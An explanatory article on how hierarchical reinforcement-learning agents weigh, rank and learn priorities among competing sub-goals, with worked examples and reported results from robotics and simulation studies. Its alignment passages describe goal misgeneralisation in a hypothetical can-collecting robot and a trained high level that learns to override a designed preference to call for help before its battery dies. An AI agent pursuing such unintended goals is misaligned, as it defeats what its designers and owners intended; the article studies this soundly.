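# Learned prioritisation in hierarchical AI agents

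## What does it mean for an agent's priorities to be learned?

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions at two or more levels. The high level picks an intermediate aim, or sub-goal, such as reaching a charging dock, and the low level chooses the movements to achieve it. Most such agents have several sub-goals at once, which compete for the same wheels, battery and time. The agent's priorities determine which sub-goal takes precedence, and by how much. In older robots, an engineer set these priorities in advance. In some newer systems, from simulated foragers on a small grid to language models that delegate work to other language models, training determines these priorities at least partly.

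Most of the terms for describing learned priorities come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The example of a household robot is enough to introduce these terms.

### One robot, one reward

One example is a robot that collects empty drink cans around a house and runs on a rechargeable battery. Sutton and Barto use nearly the same example, set in an office, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *state* is the information the robot uses to choose what to do. In the simplest version, this is only the battery level, high or low. The robot's *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, to go back and recharge. After each step the robot receives a single number, the *reward*. It gets +1 for every can and −3 if the battery dies during a search and a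 person has to rescue it. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, for example "search on high, recharge on low".

Later rewards count for less than early ones. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, the robot tries to maximise the expected sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the third step from now counts 0.81. The *value* of an action in a given state, or its *Q-value*, is the sum to expect if the robot takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards.

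An example with invented numbers shows how a priority arises. Suppose searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. A high battery stays high after a search 80% of the time, and a low battery lasts through a search 70% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and the policy just mentioned, recharging on a low battery has a value of about 15.3, while searching and waiting each have a value of about 14.7. The robot should therefore recharge, even though recharging earns no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0, the robot would count only the next reward, so it would wait and collect one can on average.

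The robot can learn from experience to put charging before collecting cans. No one programmed that order, which follows from the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities. But the designer did set the relative weight of the two aims, by making the penalty for one rescue equal to the reward for three cans. If the penalty were only half a can, searching on a low battery would be the better choice, with a value of about 15.4.

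### Two levels

In *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth point out that a robot's slow reasoning about distant goals is hard to reconcile with fast reactions such as dodging an obstacle. They propose a stack of controllers in which each layer sends commands to the layer below and gets a simplified report back. In their example of a delivery robot, the top layer holds a list of places to visit and sends down the coordinates of the next one with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something, and reports back when the robot arrives or the limit runs out. The top layer waits for this report before sending the next target.

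The can-collecting robot can be divided in the same way. A *high-level controller* chooses between collecting, charging and keeping out of people's way, perhaps once a minute, and a *low-level controller* sets the wheel speeds many times a second to carry out that choice. Each level can be a learning agent. Sutton and Barto note that one agent's high-level decisions can form part of a lower-level agent's state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) use the term *option* for a behaviour that lasts several steps and that a higher level can select as if it were a single action.

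### Weight, rank and the right to interrupt

"Charging has priority over collecting" can mean three different things in such a robot.

An agent's learned priorities can be weights on its sub-goals. A robot that collects cans and recharges at a dock scores every available action separately for each sub-goal, multiplies the scores by, say, 0.7 for charging and 0.3 for collecting, and takes the action with the highest total. Collecting still has some influence, so if two routes to the dock are equally short, the robot takes the one that passes the cans.

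Priority can also mean a rank. The agent charges whenever it needs to, and collects cans only when it doesn't need to charge. Under a strict rank, it won't delay charging even briefly, no matter how many cans it could collect by waiting.

Priority can also mean the right to interrupt a task already under way. Suppose charging outranks collecting, but the high-level controller makes a new choice only when a search ends. If the battery runs low during a search, charging has to wait despite its higher rank. The delivery robot has this limitation. An urgent errand added to the front of its list could wait 200 steps, because the top layer cannot withdraw a target once it has set one.

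In engineering, *arbitration* is the step that turns competing demands into one action, or into one choice of which component acts. Two designs from mobile robotics show how people can specify arbitration by hand.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, set priorities mainly by letting some layers of the controller interrupt others. In his *subsumption architecture*, all the layers run at once. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching things, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Brooks debugged each layer, left it unchanged from then on, and added the next on top. A higher layer overrides the layers below through extra wires into them. A suppressing wire replaces a module's incoming messages with its own for a fixed time, and an inhibiting wire blocks a module's output for a fixed time.

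Brooks's wandering layer (layer 1) can override the layer that avoids obstacles (layer 0), but it is wired to take obstacles into account. Its steering module takes in the repulsive force that layer 0 computes from sonar and turns its own heading away from obstacles before it overrides anything. The emergency stop in layer 0 stays connected throughout. In simulation, with all three layers running, the robot stopped wandering while it followed two corridors, still went round a square obstacle, and resumed wandering afterwards. The physical robot stood still when a sonar error placed its goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Another hand-built module resolves this by starting a scan for a new corridor once the robot has been idle for a few seconds.

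The Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), from Carnegie Mellon University (Rosenblatt, 1997), uses weights instead. Behaviours such as road following, obstacle avoidance and goal seeking each vote on every possible steering command, from −1 (against) to +1 (for). An arbiter multiplies each vote by its behaviour's weight, adds up the results and sends the winning command to the vehicle. If one behaviour favours passing a tree on the left and another favours passing it on the right, averaging their commands would steer the vehicle into the tree, whereas voting lets behaviours oppose that course.

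In an invented example, obstacle avoidance votes +1 for a soft left turn and +0.2 for straight ahead, while goal seeking votes +0.4 and +1. With weights of 0.75 for avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, soft left wins by 0.85 to 0.40. With the weights swapped, straight ahead wins by 0.80 to 0.55. In practice, DAMN was less sensitive to the weights than this example suggests. Vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and also with 0.9 and 0.1. This is probably because the avoidance behaviour votes more strongly the closer an obstacle is, so the priority depends partly on the votes and not only on the weights.

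One of DAMN's road-following behaviours was a neural network, ALVINN, which had learned to match camera images to steering commands. So the vehicle had a learned skill, but its user still typed in how much that skill counted.

### Where a fixed order goes wrong

*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey, reports that most implementations of behaviour-based robots use a built-in or fixed order of priorities. Brooks himself wrote that the relative importance of goals often depends on context, which a fixed order cannot reflect. He gave the example of a robot that inspects railway track. When a train is coming, getting off the line matters far more than checking the last ten ties.

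A designer can handle such cases with triggers. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook, describes a robot that runs a "Do Other Tasks" controller until its battery is low enough for a higher-ranked "Recharge if Needed" controller to take over. But the designer has to anticipate each case and choose each threshold. "Recharge when low" works until someone unplugs the dock. A robot that still follows the rule will then use its last charge waiting at a dock that can't recharge it. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of reversal in a simulated explorer. Early on, the agent may have to put seeking energy first, but once it can no longer replenish its energy, it may do better to spend what is left on its other objectives.

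### Four things that can be given or learned

An agent's priorities can change with its state without being learned. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) compared simulated foragers that have to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation. One agent gave all four of its internal channels the same attention setting, 0.65. Another gave 0.90 to the channel it currently took to be most needed and 0.567 to each of the other three, which kept the total the same. The attentive agent survived 41% of trials, while the 95% confidence interval for the uniform agent's survival rate ran from 16% to 24%. Shifting priorities greatly improved survival, but the agents learned only a model of their observations during the runs, and the researchers wrote the rule for shifting attention.

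It therefore helps to ask where four parts of any system came from: the list of objectives, their weights or ranks, the timing of switches between them, and the top-level reward that the other three serve.

People usually choose the list of objectives. Liu and colleagues gave their agent three: achievement, energy and safety. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) review many methods by which an agent can find its own sub-goals and options. They note that structure from a human expert can make learning much easier when it suits the environment and can hamper it badly when it does not, while discovering structure requires computation and often extra experience.

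Liu and colleagues set out to learn the weights. They first train a low-level controller that can act under any weighting of the three objectives, and then freeze it. A separate network on top reads the state s and outputs a weight vector w, three numbers that sum to 1. The frozen controller takes the action a with the largest weighted value, w · Q(s, a, w), where Q lists one value per objective. The researchers train the top network only on a high-level reward such as long-term survival, without programming in a rule like "when energy is low, prioritise energy". In experiments in grid worlds the researchers built, the learned weights beat the fixed and handcrafted ones they tried. These results show that an agent can learn such a rule, but not how well the method works in other environments.

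The timing of the same agent's switches is partly designed and partly learned. Its designers made the network recompute the weights at every step, but training determines at which steps the weights change. In the delivery robot, by contrast, the designers set both the arrival test and the 200-step limit.

The top-level reward is the hardest of the four to do without. Sutton and Barto place its computation outside the agent because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Researchers can still search for a reward. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) compares 312,130 candidate reward functions in each of two environments, with 300 simulated lifetimes per candidate, and keeps the one that leads to the most time steps spent at the food. The researchers chose that measure, so the search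 still relies on a fixed goal, which is now used to select the reward.

"Learned priorities" nearly always means that training produced some of the four. Liu and colleagues describe preferences that a high-level goal generates autonomously. That description is fair for the weights, but people supplied the objectives, the step-by-step schedule and the survival reward.

### Why the difference matters for alignment

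Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, and hand-set priorities can fail at this in a known way. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding an agent for sub-goals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Learning the weights under a top-level reward for winning partly solves this, since captures then count only as far as they help to win. But learned priorities are harder to check in advance, whereas anyone can read Brooks's wiring diagram, or DAMN's weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and object before the robot moves.

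A learned priority is harder to inspect than a written one. An observer of the simulated explorer can print its three weights at any step, which is more than most neural networks allow, but the rule that produces them is spread across the network's parameters, and there are too many possible states to test them all. Klissarov and colleagues see some promise in hierarchy because a person can follow and correct a robot that proceeds by "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than one that shows only the forces at its joints. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce such readable behaviour. Even a readable sub-goal doesn't show why the agent chose it over the others.

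A learned priority may also hold only in situations like those of training. Suppose the can-collecting robot trained in homes where its battery always ran low in the evening. It may have learned to charge when the battery is low, or to charge when the room is dark. Both rules led to the same behaviour in those homes and earned the same reward, so the training record wouldn't show which one the robot had learned. In a house with the shutters closed at noon, a robot with the second rule would leave the cans and drive to its dock with a full battery. On a bright summer evening, it would keep collecting until its battery ran out. This is a small example of *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one.

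## How can an agent choose one action when its sub-goals disagree?

The main arbitration rules all start from a value for each action under each sub-goal. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot can take action A, B or C. One part of its controller, or *module*, estimates how much energy each action will bring in the long run, and a second module does the same for deliveries.

| Action | Energy value | Delivery value |
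|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 |

Action A is best for energy, B is best for deliveries, and C is second best for both. Three reasonable rules lead to three different choices from this table.

### Adding the values

The simplest rule is to add the values up. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each module its own reward and its own learning process. Every module sends a central arbitrator its Q-value for every possible action, and the arbitrator takes the action a that maximises

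Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The totals are 11 for A, 10 for B and 13 for C, so the robot takes C. The example shows one reason Russell and Zimdars prefer this design to one in which modules only recommend an action. If each module had recommended only its highest-scoring action, the arbitrator would have had to choose between A and B.

The arbitrator can weight the values, as DAMN does with votes. If the two weights sum to 1, the robot takes A when the delivery weight is below 0.375, C when it is between 0.375 and about 0.71, and B when it is higher. The weight can therefore change a lot within one of these ranges without affecting the action, and then a small further change can switch it.

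Some compromises will not be chosen under any weights. Suppose C were worth 5 for energy and 4 for deliveries. It would still beat B on energy and A on deliveries, but either A or B would have a higher total at every setting of the weights. A designer who wanted the robot to take C would need a different rule.

### Values that assume too much

C's total of 13 is correct only if the robot can collect both the 7 and the 6. Suppose C leads to a junction where the robot can take only one of two roads. One goes to a charging dock and is worth 7 for energy and nothing for deliveries. The other goes to a customer and is worth 6 for deliveries and nothing for energy. C is then worth at most 7, which is less than A's 11.

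Modules that learn separately will still arrive at the values in the table. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, module i adjusts its estimate Qᵢ(s, a) after each step towards

rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(s′, b)

where rᵢ is the module's own reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. The maximum builds in the assumption that the next action will be the best one for this module. The energy module's 7 therefore assumes a turn towards the dock, and the delivery module's 6 assumes a turn towards the customer. Errors of this kind always inflate the total, because the sum of each module's best case can't be lower than the best total that any single action offers. At the junction, the two figures are 13 and 7.

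A method called *Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

At the junction, the arbitrator compares 7 + 0 with 0 + 6 and turns towards the dock. The delivery module then learns that C brings no deliveries, C's total falls to 7 (if we ignore discounting), and the robot chooses A. The modules' Sarsa updates add up to the same update that one undivided Sarsa learner would make for the summed reward, so splitting the agent up loses nothing. Russell and Zimdars report that the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every module uses Sarsa, and a suboptimal one if the modules use Q-learning. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* gives the same reason for preferring Sarsa, which is that the modules don't directly control what the agent does. It also notes that Sprague and Ballard's GM-Sarsa, published the same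 year as Russell and Zimdars's method, is equivalent to it.

Values learned with Sarsa describe what happens under the current arbitration, so if somebody changes the weights or adds a module, all the modules have to learn again. Summing with Sarsa therefore fits best where a gain on one sub-goal can make up for a loss on another, and where the relative weights of the sub-goals stay fixed.

### The largest loss

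Adding up the sub-goals' values can also let many small needs outweigh one urgent need. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, warned that when there are many modules, one that faces an irrecoverable state may be unable to overcome the majority. His alternative, *W-learning*, chooses the action preferred by the module that would lose most if it were overruled.

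Each module i proposes its favourite action aᵢ with a strength Wᵢ(s), and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest strength. Every other module then adjusts its own strength towards

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(s′, b))

The first term is the module's predicted value if the robot takes its preferred action, and the bracket is the value it receives when the robot takes a different one. The winning module's strength is left unchanged. That module loses nothing because the robot takes its preferred action, so an update would pull its strength towards zero until another module overtook it, and the lead would keep changing.

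In W-learning, a module needs to observe only its own reward and the next state, not the meaning of the other modules' actions, so the method suits modules with different sets of actions. When the modules share a set of actions, each can calculate its loss immediately. In *negotiated W-learning*, the strength of module i is Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aₖ), where aₖ is the action of the module currently leading. If the delivery module leads with B, the energy module would lose 10 − 2 = 8, so it takes the lead with A. The delivery module would now lose 8 − 1 = 7, which is less than 8, so the robot takes A. The result is the same if the energy module leads first.

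Neither module proposes C, so the agent never considers it, although the energy module would lose only 3 and the delivery module only 2. Humphrys describes the rule as "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness", but in this example it finds the minimum only among the proposed actions. The calculation also assumes that the agent will take the module's preferred actions from the next step onwards, so a module that is repeatedly overruled loses more than its strength indicates.

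Humphrys tested these rules on a simulated house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge at a plug. A single Q-learner with one overall reward scored 6.3 points per 100 steps. W-learning scored 13.4, or 14.9 when each module's strength could depend on everything the robot sensed. Negotiated W-learning had the best score, 18.2, and averaged 2.3 rounds of comparison per step.

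A cruder rule, which takes the action with the highest single Q-value in any module, scored 15.3. Humphrys had expected it to do worse, because it ignores how little the winning module might lose by taking another action. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.1 and 1.0 in one module, and 0 and 0.9 in another. The crude rule takes the first action, for a total of 1.1, while the largest-loss rule takes the second, for a total of 1.9. He suggests that such conflicts hardly arose in the house, where two actions with similar values for one module were usually moves in similar directions, and so had similar values for the other modules too.

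These scores don't show that the largest-loss rule is better than adding, because Humphrys described adding but did not test it. Each score for a largest-loss or highest-value rule also comes from using the best set of module rewards that a genetic algorithm found for that rule. A later version of W-learning, in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024), uses two neural networks per objective, one for the Q-values and one for the strengths. It chooses software configurations, balancing response time against the cost of reconfiguring.

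### Ranking with a tolerance

Under both of these rules, enough of one sub-goal can outweigh another. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for cases where it shouldn't. *Lexicographic* ordering works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent starts with the set K₀ of all actions and shortens it once for each objective, in order of rank:

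Kᵢ = the actions a in Kᵢ₋₁ for which Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ (the highest Qᵢ in Kᵢ₋₁) − τ

The number τ is a *tolerance*, which determines how close two values must be to count as tied. With deliveries first and a tolerance of 1, only actions with a delivery value of at least 7 remain. B is the only such action, so the robot takes it without comparing energy values. With a tolerance of 2, C also remains, and the robot takes it because it has a higher energy value than B.

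The algorithm also deals with the problem at the junction, because it updates the values of a lower-ranked objective by taking the maximum only over actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow. When deliveries rank first, the energy module's update excludes the road to the dock, so the module learns that C is worth nothing for energy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. The agent must have finitely many states and actions, and must keep trying every action in every state. The tolerance τ must be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which generally can't be known in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove a weaker guarantee for the top two objectives, which limits the eventual shortfall on each to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.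 Small concessions at each step can add up, so with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 10.

The table shows the drawback of a strict ranking, since choosing B over C gains 2 on deliveries but gives up 5 on energy. In a larger example, Humphrys hand-wrote a strict hierarchy for a house robot, which attended to people only when there was no fire, and to dirt only when there was neither fire nor people. It scored 8.6, less than half the score of negotiated W-learning. Some of that gap may be due to his particular program, but he also concluded that the best behaviour in this world was not a strict hierarchy, because the robot did better by partly serving one goal on the way to another.

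Skalse and colleagues got more mixed results. Their agents had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. In a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on a tenth of its steps, one of their algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two others that used the same ranking were about as safe as most of the competing methods and earned the most reward. So how much reward an agent gives up for safety depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the ranking.

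In a third environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection, and every algorithm collided about as often as a random driver. The agents with ranked objectives still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on the first objective moves on to the second. This is worrying when the first objective is a safety rule, because the car kept driving even though it ranked avoiding collisions first.

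A strict ranking makes most sense when trading away the top objective would be unacceptable. Skalse and colleagues also suggest using one when a designer wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe a policy can be. A ranking works without that figure, which methods that impose a fixed safety limit need in advance. Their algorithms aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

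### Weights and units

Suppose the delivery robot's designer starts counting parcels instead of crates, and each crate holds three parcels. The delivery values triple to 3, 24 and 18. Deliveries are no more important than before, but the totals are now 13 for A, 26 for B and 25 for C, so the equal-weight sum picks B instead of C. Keeping the original values and setting the weights to 0.25 for energy and 0.75 for deliveries would have the same effect. The designer therefore can't interpret a weight without knowing the scale of the values it multiplies.

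The largest-loss rule has the same weakness. The delivery module would now lose 21 by being overruled, against 8 for the energy module, so the robot switches from A to B. Ranking is less sensitive to units, since changing them cannot alter which objective comes first, but a fixed tolerance still depends on them. A tolerance of 2 kept C under the old delivery values but eliminates it under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best value when the scale of the reward is unknown. A tolerance of 25% keeps both B and C, whether the robot counts crates or parcels.

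The module rewards in Humphrys's results are settings that made a particular rule work in a particular house, so they don't measure how much each goal matters. In the overall score, putting out a fire earned 5 points, more than anything else, and identifying a person earned nothing directly. Yet in the best set of rewards for negotiated W-learning, the module for identifying people had the highest reward, 1.00, while the fire module had 0.34. For the rule that obeys the highest single Q-value, the search gave the fire module 1.00.

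DAMN limits the problem by keeping all votes on one fixed scale. Liu and colleagues' explorer, which learns its weight vector, can adapt to a change of units by retraining. But anyone who reads an agent's weights, or infers them from its behaviour, must also know the units.

### Changing the weights without learning again

Sarsa ties a module's values to one set of weights, which is awkward for an agent whose priorities shift during the day. *Generalised policy improvement* gets round this by keeping several complete policies and recording how well each one serves every sub-goal. For a weight vector w, the value of following policy π after action a is

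Q_w(π, s, a) = w₁Q₁(π, s, a) + w₂Q₂(π, s, a) + …

The agent finds the best policy to follow after each action, and then takes the action with the highest resulting value:

choose the action a that maximises max_π Q_w(π, s, a)

Suppose the robot has two policies, and at the junction the charging policy turns towards the dock while the delivering policy turns towards the customer. After C, the charging policy scores 7 for energy and 0 for deliveries, and the delivering policy scores 0 for energy and 6 for deliveries. With equal weights, the totals are 7 and 6, and C is worth the higher one, 7. If A and B leave no further choices, they keep their totals of 11 and 10, so the robot takes A. When the weights change, the robot only has to redo this arithmetic.

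*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, if the recorded values are exact, the combined behaviour is never worse than any of the policies it combines. It can still be worse than the best possible behaviour. Suppose the junction also has a third road, to a customer with a charging point, worth 6.5 for energy and 5.5 for deliveries. C is then worth 12, more than A. But at the junction the charging policy goes to the dock and the delivering policy goes to the first customer, so neither takes the third road. The robot therefore still values C at 7 and never gets to the junction.

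In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) let a higher level change the weights while the agent acts. They compare each learned skill to a piano key and each weight vector to a chord. The higher level chooses a chord, and the rule above turns it into actions until the rule selects a special action that ends the chord. The higher level then chooses again. A negative weight steers the agent away from something.

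A keyboard could get the robot onto the third road. With a weight of 1 on energy and −4 on deliveries, A is worth 6, B is worth −30 and C is worth 7, so the robot takes C. At the junction the higher level switches to equal weights, and the third road scores highest, with 12. The first chord penalises deliveries heavily, although it is meant to get the robot to a place where it can both charge and deliver. The weights at a given moment may therefore only be a way to steer the agent, and need not reflect its ultimate goal.

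In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues simulated an animal-like forager that had to keep two nutrients within target ranges. It learned one skill for each nutrient, and a higher level chose among eight combinations of these skills, called chords, which made each nutrient wanted, unwanted or irrelevant. Without chords, whether the skills helped depended heavily on the target ranges, and a learner with no skills sometimes did better. Combining the skills through chords produced useful behaviour even where they were of little use separately.

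In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions had to reach targets in any direction. Barreto and colleagues compared their rule with one that adds up the skills' values, where each value assumes that the robot will keep following that skill alone. Their rule did better and made more progress in the intended directions. This would be expected if the totals were inflated, meaning higher than the robot could achieve, although the researchers offer their explanation only as a possible one.

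Klissarov and colleagues note that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may rule out optimal behaviour, and earlier work on the option keyboard left the choice of skills to people. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues automate that choice in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025). Storing an optimal policy for each weighting of the objectives that needs its own would guarantee optimal behaviour for every weighting, but the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their algorithm instead starts with a single policy, for example one trained on equal weights. It then repeatedly looks for weightings that the keyboard can't yet handle optimally, trains a new policy for one of them, and discards policies that have become redundant.

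Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished set of policies lets the option keyboard behave optimally for any fixed weighting of the objectives. The set never needs more policies than the exhaustive method and often needs far fewer. In their experiments, their method's advantage over methods based on generalised policy improvement grew with the number of objectives. The proof also covers certain tasks that no fixed weighting can express, but only for objectives that somebody has already listed. It assumes that a higher level has learned which combination of policies to use in each state.

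## How can a higher level learn how much weight each sub-goal gets?

A higher level can learn to set weights by trial and error. Its action is a weight vector, which a low-level controller acts on, and a top-level reward then measures how good the choice was. The option keyboard has a higher level of this kind, but it could choose from only eight chords in the foraging experiment. Two systems from 2026 allow many more weightings. Liu and colleagues let their simulated explorer use any weights that sum to 1, and an agent that plays the computer game NetHack chooses among 243 combinations of five rewards.

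### A low level that accepts any weights

The explorer's main test is a game on a 3-by-3 grid, which holds a tree with one to four fruits and a box with one to three batteries. The agent can move in four directions, collect something or ask for help. It starts with 6 points of energy and uses one on every action. A battery refills the agent's energy, and each fruit adds 5 achievement points. The game ends when the agent asks for help or runs out of energy, and running out also deducts 10 achievement points.

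Training has two stages. In the first, the low-level controller learns by *envelope Q-learning*, a method that Yang, Sun and Narasimhan proposed in 2019. An ordinary Q-learning network takes in a state and estimates one value for each action. This network takes in a state s and a weight vector w, and estimates two values for each action, one per objective. It aims at the values of whichever policy has the highest weighted total:

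Q(s, a, w) = the values Q^π(s, a) of the policy π that maximises w · Q^π(s, a)

A single network therefore holds a whole family of policies. The outcomes that are best under at least one weighting form the "envelope", the outer boundary of what these policies can achieve. Before freezing the trained controller, Liu and colleagues tested it with 11 fixed weightings. It collected 0.43 fruits per game with all the weight on energy and 1.99 with all the weight on achievement, so the weights changed its behaviour in the intended direction.

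In the second stage, the high-level network learns to turn the state into a weight vector w for the frozen controller. The state here includes the agent's position and energy and the remaining fruit and batteries. After each step, the network receives a reward of 1 if the agent is still alive and 0 if the game has ended.

There are infinitely many weight vectors, so the agent can't compare them one by one. Instead, a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict how much survival reward will follow if the high level outputs w in state s. After each step, the critic's estimate moves towards

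r + γ Q_out(s′, w′)

where r is the survival reward, Q_out is the critic's own prediction, and w′ is the weight vector that the high level would output in the next state s′. The second term drops out once the game is over. The high-level network then adjusts its weights in whichever direction raises the critic's prediction.

The low level computes its values as if the weights will stay the same for the rest of the game, which is false whenever the high level changes them. Separate Q-learning modules have a similar flaw, because each computes its values as if the agent will take that module's preferred action at the next junction. The flaw does less harm here because the high level only has to find weights that lead to useful actions, which it learns from how long the agent survives.

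### How long the agents survived

Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with fixed weights, two handwritten rules, and an agent without weights that learned its actions directly from the survival reward. One handwritten rule puts all the weight on energy while any battery remains, and all of it on achievement afterwards. The other gives a weight of 0.9 to energy when the agent has 3 or fewer energy points, and to achievement otherwise. The results come from 200,000 games, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

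| Controller | Steps survived | Requests for help per game | Fruits per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on survival | 16.00 ± 4.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 ± 4.18 | 0.64 | 1.37 |
| Handwritten battery rule | 14.53 ± 4.11 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 each) | 12.88 ± 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Handwritten energy rule | 11.81 ± 5.21 | 0.90 | 1.47 |

The spreads are wide mainly because some games contain more batteries than others. An agent that collects each battery with its last point of energy survives 6 steps plus 5 for every battery, so it lasts 11, 16 or 21 steps with one, two or three batteries. If the three cases are equally likely, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 4.08. Direct training produces exactly these figures, so its agent seems to play about as well as possible.

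Over so many games, the 0.44-step difference between the learned weights and the battery rule is very unlikely to be due to chance in the games themselves. But the difference is small, and the comparison doesn't show how much it would change if the researchers trained the high level again. The learned weights close about two-thirds of the 3.12-step gap between the best fixed weights and direct training, and the battery rule closes about half, so a designer could have got most of the learned weights' benefit by writing a single line of code.

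However, that designer would have had to pick the right line. The energy rule sounds just as sensible, but it did worse than leaving both weights at 0.5. The best argument for learning the weights in this game is that nobody had to know in advance that the number of batteries was a better cue than the energy level.

The requests for help are a side effect of the low-level training. Every action reduces the energy reward by one point, so once no batteries are left, a controller that gives most weight to energy scores best by asking for help, which ends the game. Under every fixed weighting, the agent asked for help in almost every game. The learned weights reduced this to 64%, compared with 3% for direct training.

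In the remaining 36% of games, the agent presumably ran out of energy. The low-level objectives deduct 10 achievement points for this, but under the survival reward it is no worse than asking for help. The owner of a real robot would probably prefer it to call for help before its battery died. A high level rewarded only for the number of steps survived can learn to override that preference, even though the designers built it into the low level.

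Liu and colleagues' agent collected far more fruit than the directly trained one, probably because all the behaviours it could choose from came from a controller that had learned to collect fruit. They present this as a richer organisation of behaviour, but the agent gets no survival reward for collecting fruit, and the amount it collected fell during the high level's training.

### When the weights change

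Liu and colleagues recorded the weights in 15,009 states from 1,000 games. More than half of the weight vectors were closest to pure energy, and 2,760 (about 18%) were closest to pure achievement. In 93.3% of those 2,760 states, there was no battery left to collect.

So the high level had largely learned the distinction that the handwritten battery rule makes, which would explain why agents using either one survive for similar lengths of time. The 93.3% doesn't measure how often the agent switched to achievement once the batteries were gone, so the two rules may still differ in those states.

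The agent may switch to prioritising achievement because doing so delays the end of the game. When no batteries are left, a controller that prioritises energy asks for help, whereas one that prioritises achievement keeps looking for fruit, so the game continues. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agent's goal has changed from staying alive to gathering fruit.

In one game that Liu and colleagues describe, nearly all the weight was on energy for about five steps. Just before the agent collected a battery, the weights moved to 0.27 for achievement and 0.73 for energy. They then moved to pure achievement as the agent went for fruit, and back towards energy when its energy ran low. Across all the games, the weights stayed near pure energy for about 3 steps at a time and near pure achievement for about 2.5, while mixed weightings usually lasted one step. The high-level network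 has no memory, so a priority lasts only as long as the current state keeps producing it. The researchers call these weights "emotional preferences", after a theory in which emotions regulate which goal comes first, but they don't claim that the agent feels anything.

### What the agent loses by using only pretrained behaviours

The high level can't invent actions. In each state it can only select from the actions that the frozen controller would take under some weighting. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much survival value this costs, compared with the best possible policy:

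loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V

V is the highest value that the best policy reaches in any state. The error ε measures how badly the pretrained behaviours match that policy. It is the sum of the differences between the best policy's action probabilities and those of the closest mixture of pretrained behaviours, in the state where that sum is largest.

The limit is less informative for this agent than it looks. The low level always picks a single action, and so does at least one best policy. In each state, the difference is therefore 0 if some weighting leads to the best action and 2 if none does. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a single state where the difference is 2 raises the limit to 198 times V. But the agent can't lose more than V, because survival rewards are never negative.

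ε is zero when every state has at least one weighting that leads to the best action. A high level that chooses well then loses nothing by working through weights. The designer of a low-level controller can therefore aim to cover every action the top-level goal might need.

Liu and colleagues attribute the one-step gap between learned weights and direct training to missing behaviours. The high level might also have failed to find the best available weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers suggest varying the range of pretrained behaviours to see whether the gap shrinks as their theory predicts.

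### A third objective

A harder version of the game has a 4-by-4 grid, a danger zone and a third objective, safety. Entering the centre of the zone ends the game, and entering any other part ends it half the time. With learned weights, the agent survived 14.81 steps on average, compared with 16.26 for direct training. The battery rule averaged 14.39 steps, and the best fixed weights, which put all the weight on energy, averaged 14.24. The lead over the battery rule is again about 0.4 steps, but the standard deviations are more than 9. Requests for help no longer differed much, at 0.59 per game with learned weights and 0.64 with direct training.

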